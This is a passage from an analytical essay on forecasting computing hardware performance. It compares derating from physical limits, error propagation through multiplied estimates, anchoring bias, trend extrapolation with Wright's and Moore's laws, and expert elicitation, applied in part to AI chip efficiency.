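Derating is an argument as well as a calculation. To get from an ideal figure to a forecast of real machines, an estimator has to assume that:

1. the ceiling applies to the machines people will build;
2. the list of losses is complete;
3. each factor is about right;
4. architecture and number format stay the same;
5. there is a way to attach a date to the result.

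If all five assumptions hold, the forecast follows by division. Each has failed in at least one of the cases so far, but some failures harm the forecast much more than others.

### Testing the assumptions

A ceiling can fail even if its physics is correct. Hoeneisen and Mead's 1972 limit on channel length assumed an oxide layer too thick for electrons to tunnel through, but manufacturers later used thinner layers and accepted the leakage. It is best to state such assumptions as part of the ceiling. If a ceiling is said to apply only to chips that throw away their signal energy, rather than to all computers, readers can see which development would make it irrelevant.

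The 2008 exascale study left cooling and power supplies out of its 68-megawatt estimate. Omitting a loss makes a forecast too optimistic, and counting one twice makes it too pessimistic. A reader can spot a double-counted loss in the table, but not a missing one. An estimator can guard against missing losses by applying the same adjustments to an existing machine and comparing the result with its real performance. DeBenedictis's adjustments give Red Storm 4.5 times its real speed, and dividing by 4.5 would have allowed for losses that nobody had identified. This correction works for future machines only if those losses stay the same size.

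Individual factors can be far off. Judged against Kairos, the 2005 ceiling probably put the energy gates use at a thirty-sixth of today's level and overstated the overhead around them about twentyfold. A defender can answer that only the product has to be right. Such errors may also cancel partly because designers work on whatever wastes the most power. When supply voltage stopped falling, they turned to reducing the overhead instead. If this happens regularly, the product is easier to predict than any of its factors. The argument is reasonable, but one case isn't enough to establish it.

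The assumption about architecture and format has proved the least accurate. Nvidia's B300 has a fiftieth of the H100's FP64 speed because its buyers want low-precision formats. An estimator can keep the method sound by making a separate estimate for each format, but this makes it less useful as a forecast because someone still has to predict which format chipmakers will favour.

Even if the performance figure is sound, the date when hardware will reach it depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. A machine would have to be 36% more efficient than Kairos to reach the 2005 ceiling. The Green500 leaders would get there in about 11 months at their 2016 to 2022 rate of improvement, but would need about seven years at the rate since then. Someone planning for the computing available in 2030 needs a date, though DeBenedictis did not, because he was asking whether research on reversible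 logic was worth funding.

### How errors combine

Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so the usual rule for sums applies. If the errors in n steps are independent and have standard deviations of σ₁ to σₙ orders of magnitude, the standard deviation of the result is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²).

If five adjustments are each independently uncertain by a factor of 2 (0.30 orders of magnitude), their product is uncertain by √5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.7 either way. This is much less than 2⁵ = 32 because high and low errors partly cancel.

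Errors in the steps cancel less when they are positively correlated. If the log error of each of n steps has standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total log error is σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ). When ρ = 1, this equals nσ and the errors don't cancel at all.

| Correlation between steps | Spread of the result, orders of magnitude | Factor either way |
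|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 32 |

Even a weak correlation between errors in different steps matters. It can come from the estimator, since a person who is optimistic about one step is probably optimistic about the next. It can also come from the hardware. Supply voltage affects gate energy, wire energy and leakage, so a mistake about voltage causes errors in several steps.

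Multiplying the extremes of every range has the opposite fault, because it makes the final range too wide. Ho and colleagues give a 33-fold range for the heat per transistor switch and a 100-fold range for the number of switches per operation, so the product spans a factor of 3,300. If the two quantities are independent, a range spanning a factor of only about 330 is about as likely to contain the true product as each original range is to contain its true value. This is one reason to sample from the ranges, as they did for their final figure.

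The rule also implies that reducing the largest uncertainty improves the estimate most. If one step is uncertain by a factor of 20 and the other four by a factor of 2 each, the result is uncertain by a factor of 27. Making those four steps exact would only reduce this to 20. On DeBenedictis's chart, measuring how many gates switch per floating-point operation would have improved the estimate much more than better physics for the noise step.

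All this assumes that experts know how uncertain they are, but they often don't. The University of Cambridge describes an April 2020 survey in which 140 UK experts made four numerical predictions about COVID-19, giving ranges that they were 75% sure would contain the answer. Only 44% of the answers fell within those ranges. If the errors followed a bell curve around the estimates, the true spread was about twice what the experts believed. Doubling the spread of each step in the five-step chain, from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4, makes the result uncertain by a factor of 22.

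Engineers may forecast transistors better than experts forecast a new disease, which is an unusually hard subject. But *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites many studies that found experts overconfident, and DeBenedictis gave single numbers even when Muehlhauser invited him to give intervals.

### A margin at every step

Engineers learn to choose safe values, which makes sense when designing a part, but in a forecast the safety margins multiply. Say an estimator makes five adjustments and, for each, picks a loss one standard deviation on the safe side, so that it has only a 16% chance of being too small. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2 at each step, the final figure is 32 times below the middle estimate. With independent errors, real hardware has only about a 1.3% chance of doing worse than that figure, even though the estimator was only moderately cautious at each step.

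Errors also compound when the adjustments are gains, but in the opposite direction. Koduri's path to zettascale multiplied four hoped-for improvements, so a little optimism about each would make the product much too high.

It is better to use the middle value at every step and apply one margin at the end. The result is still a median, and the average outcome is higher, by a factor of 3.3 in the five-step example, because a factor of 4.7 upwards adds more speed than the same factor downwards takes away. A buyer who needs a guaranteed minimum and an investor who cares about the average should therefore use different numbers from the same chain.

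### When two estimates meet

DeBenedictis checked his estimate by working up from Red Storm as well as down from the Landauer limit. In principle this is a good idea, because two independent estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 4.7, have an average uncertain by a factor of only 3.

If the two estimates instead share so many assumptions that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is uncertain by a factor of 4.3, hardly better than either alone. The typical gap between them also shrinks from a factor of 9 to a factor of 2.7, so they look more convincing than independent estimates would.

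The gap of about six in the 2005 chart is roughly what independent estimates of this quality would give, and the sources were mostly separate. But both paths assumed that supercomputer processors would keep roughly the same overhead as Red Storm's, so their agreement is no evidence for that assumption, and overhead is what changed most. Running the downward path on Red Storm is a harder test because the result can be checked against a known speed instead of another estimate.

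### Does breaking an estimate into parts help?

Psychologists have tested whether multiplying estimates works by asking one group to guess a quantity directly and another to estimate its components, which the researchers then multiply. In his review of this research, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), Donald MacGregor recommends the technique mainly for very large or unfamiliar quantities and warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

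Much of the evidence comes from *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), by MacGregor and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. They first reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting problems into parts improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six with more ordinary ones. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made other estimates worse.

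A physical ceiling on computing is an extreme quantity, so splitting the estimate into factors can help. Few people have any feeling for 10²⁵ operations per second, but an engineer can sensibly estimate the number of gates in a multiplier. Splitting is less useful for forecasting the price of computing next year. Cotra and several participants in the 2022 tournament misjudged current prices, and splitting their estimates would not have corrected that error.

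The experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up, so they tested knowledge of the present rather than forecasts of technology. But MacGregor's advice to use several estimators and several ways of splitting the problem seems likely to apply to forecasts too. The 2005 chart had two paths but only one estimator.

### Adjusting too little from an ideal

Starting from an ideal figure carries another risk, which psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Their participants watched the spin of a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65.

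Another of their experiments is closer to derating. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by far too little.

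Later researchers have confirmed the basic effect. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions with 6,344 people in 36 samples. For one question, participants learned either that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet or that it is lower than 45,500 feet, then estimated its height. The anchors shifted the answers to all four questions more than they had in the original research.

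The cause of anchoring is less settled than its existence. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, argues that people who start from a number they came up with themselves adjust it only until it seems plausible, so their answers tend to lie on the anchor's side of the plausible range. An estimator who starts from the Landauer limit, knows that it is far too high and cuts it until the result looks reasonable would tend to stop too high.

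Explicit derating protects against part of this, because someone who writes out the eight numbers and multiplies them won't get 512. It doesn't protect against errors in guessed factors, such as DeBenedictis's manufacturing margin of four. Without data, the natural starting point for such a factor is 1, meaning no loss, and adjusting too little from there makes the margin too small. Anchoring therefore tends to make guessed factors more optimistic, while professional caution tends to make them more pessimistic. It's hard to know which effect is stronger in a given chain without testing the chain on an existing machine.

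### Extrapolating the trend instead

Trend extrapolation has been tested much more thoroughly than derating. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used cost data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted a formula to the data up to then and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. This method, called hindcasting, gave them 37,745 errors to analyse.

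Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting the cost of technologies. In the generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. Adding parts to a model does not necessarily improve its forecasts, and this caution also applies to estimates built from long derating chains.

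For the formulas compared, the typical error was about a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 3 after twenty. When the error is measured in orders of magnitude, its square root started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.026 a year.

Wright's law and Moore's law performed alike because production usually grows exponentially too, and when it does, they give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when the growth rate changes. Suppose the price of computing fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. If cumulative output grew 2.5-fold a year, the price would fall by 26% a year. If growth slowed to 1.7-fold a year, Wright's law would predict a fall of only 16% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 26%.

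Agreement between the two laws adds little confidence in a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

### The error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a drift:

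yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock is never undone. If a shortage raises the price one year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price.

Suppose someone estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

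(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the trend perfectly. The term τ²/m comes from error in estimating the trend. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K too, and is close to 1 for long records. When the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back (τ = m), the two sources of error are equally large.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks tend to persist, so one year of unusually fast progress often follows another. After they added this correlation, the model fitted well. Forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years that they could test properly.

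The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, so computing hardware is harder to forecast than most other technologies, despite its reputation for steady progress. The figures below use the estimates for transistors (K = 0.24) and memory chips (K = 0.38), include the correlation, and compare them with the derating example.

| Forecast | Spread, orders of magnitude (arithmetic) | Factor either way |
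|---|---|---|
| Five independent derating steps, each a factor of 2 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| The same steps, fully correlated | 1.51 | 32 |
| Cost of a transistor, 10 years ahead | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Cost of a transistor, 20 years ahead | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| Cost of computer memory, 10 years ahead | 0.79 | 6.2 |
| Cost of computer memory, 20 years ahead | 1.25 | 18 |

A good derating chain is about as uncertain as a 16-year trend forecast for transistors. Over shorter periods, the trend forecast should be more accurate, unless the estimator knows the derating factors to much better than a factor of 2. This comparison makes derating look more reliable than the evidence supports, because researchers have tested the uncertainty ranges of trend forecasts on thousands of forecasts, and nobody has done that for derating chains.

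### What a trend model gives for AI chips

The same method can produce a forecast with a range. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year over the nine years between Nvidia's P100 and GB300. For technologies that improve this quickly, the relationship that Farmer and Lafond found between speed and volatility gives a K of about 0.32, which makes a five-year forecast uncertain by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The median forecast for the end of 2030 is about seven times the performance per dollar of late 2025, with roughly a two-thirds chance of a gain between 2.3-fold and 24-fold.

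Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years would give a fourfold gain over five years. A halving time of 3.5 years, among those her critic preferred, would give 2.7-fold, and the superforecasters' 4.1 years would give 2.3-fold. All three gains fall within the range, the last only just. The differences between the disputed rates are smaller than the normal noise in hardware progress over five years, but not over 50.

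The median of seven is probably somewhat high, because part of the 49% came from shorter number formats, and designers can't keep shortening them. A trend model can't account for this because it uses whatever unit the data come in. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data include television sets, whose quality rose enormously while the model tracked only the price.

Short records also make the trend uncertain. Epoch AI's sales series covers three years. For a ten-year forecast from three yearly changes, the variance term for the unknown trend, τ²/m, is about 33 and the other term, τ, is 10, so the unknown trend accounts for more than three-quarters of the variance.

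Trend models also miss breaks in the trend. Extending the trend in clock rates up to 2004 would have repeated the roadmap's mistake, because nothing in past clock rates showed that customers would refuse hotter chips. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, finds a break in the other direction. Progress sped up from around 2010, so a forecast made before then would have been too pessimistic. The data behind the error formula include breaks like these, which makes its ranges wider, but the formula can't predict when one will happen.

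### Asking experts for the answer

Researchers can instead skip the factors and ask experts directly for a future cost and a range, a method called expert elicitation. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with four statistical models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. The paper covered six energy technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of equipment for making hydrogen from water. For each, it checked forecasts starting from earlier years against costs in 2019.

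According to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary of the study published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' ranges to contain the real cost. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. But all the methods were too pessimistic, with median costs above the real ones for five of the six. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030, even though the experts' earlier ranges had missed the real cost more often.

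A large panel of experts can still forecast badly, as one did for wind power. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 163 leading specialists. Berkeley Lab reported that within about five years, costs had fallen below the experts' low-cost case, to which they had given a 10% chance. Forecasts of battery prices were also too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks that pointed to about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price that battery packs reached in 2024.

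Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Vested interests may explain some of that error. They may also help explain the semiconductor roadmap's overly optimistic clock rates, since the committee members worked for companies that needed the targets to look reachable.

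Meng and colleagues' study is the best direct comparison available, but it covers six technologies, none of them chips, over at most ten years, while governments were pushing hard to make most of them cheaper. The closest parallel in computing is the 2022 tournament, in which the superforecasters underestimated both operations per dollar and spending. They were skilled generalists, though, so their result is weak evidence of what chip designers would have forecast.

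The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend a great deal on what researchers ask the experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than estimating costs themselves. The researchers then use data on older technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped the real costs by 83% to 100%. In a version for chips, engineers might estimate how much energy it takes to move a bit between two parts of a design, and a model would forecast total performance. Dally and the exascale group did something close to this, and their efficiency figure was more accurate than an extrapolation of existing machines.

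The choice of model matters even when the inputs are good. For equipment that makes hydrogen, *The structure of technological learning* found that defensible models gave materially different costs from the same learning rate, depending, for example, on whether progress in one region spreads to others. A derating chain has the same weakness. Treating processor overhead as one fixed factor shaped the 2005 estimate as much as any number in it.

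### Using a ceiling to limit a trend

Farmer and Lafond recommend using statistical forecasts and expert opinion side by side. Derating can account for physical limits, which a trend model ignores because it extends the line indefinitely. The table below shows how soon these limits matter for AI chips if efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years. It uses the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency and uncertain by a factor of five.

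| Years after the H100 | Efficiency if the trend continues | Chance that the ceiling is lower (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 times the H100 | under 1% |
| 15 | 47 times | 18% |
| 25 | 610 times | 75% |

For the first five years, a forecaster can ignore the ceiling and would do better to study prices, formats and spending. By 25 years, the ceiling matters more than the trend. The exact percentages depend on how many electrons a signal needs, which is disputed. If the ceiling were only nine times the H100's efficiency, as Frank's figure of 100 electrons implies, the trend would reach it after about nine years.
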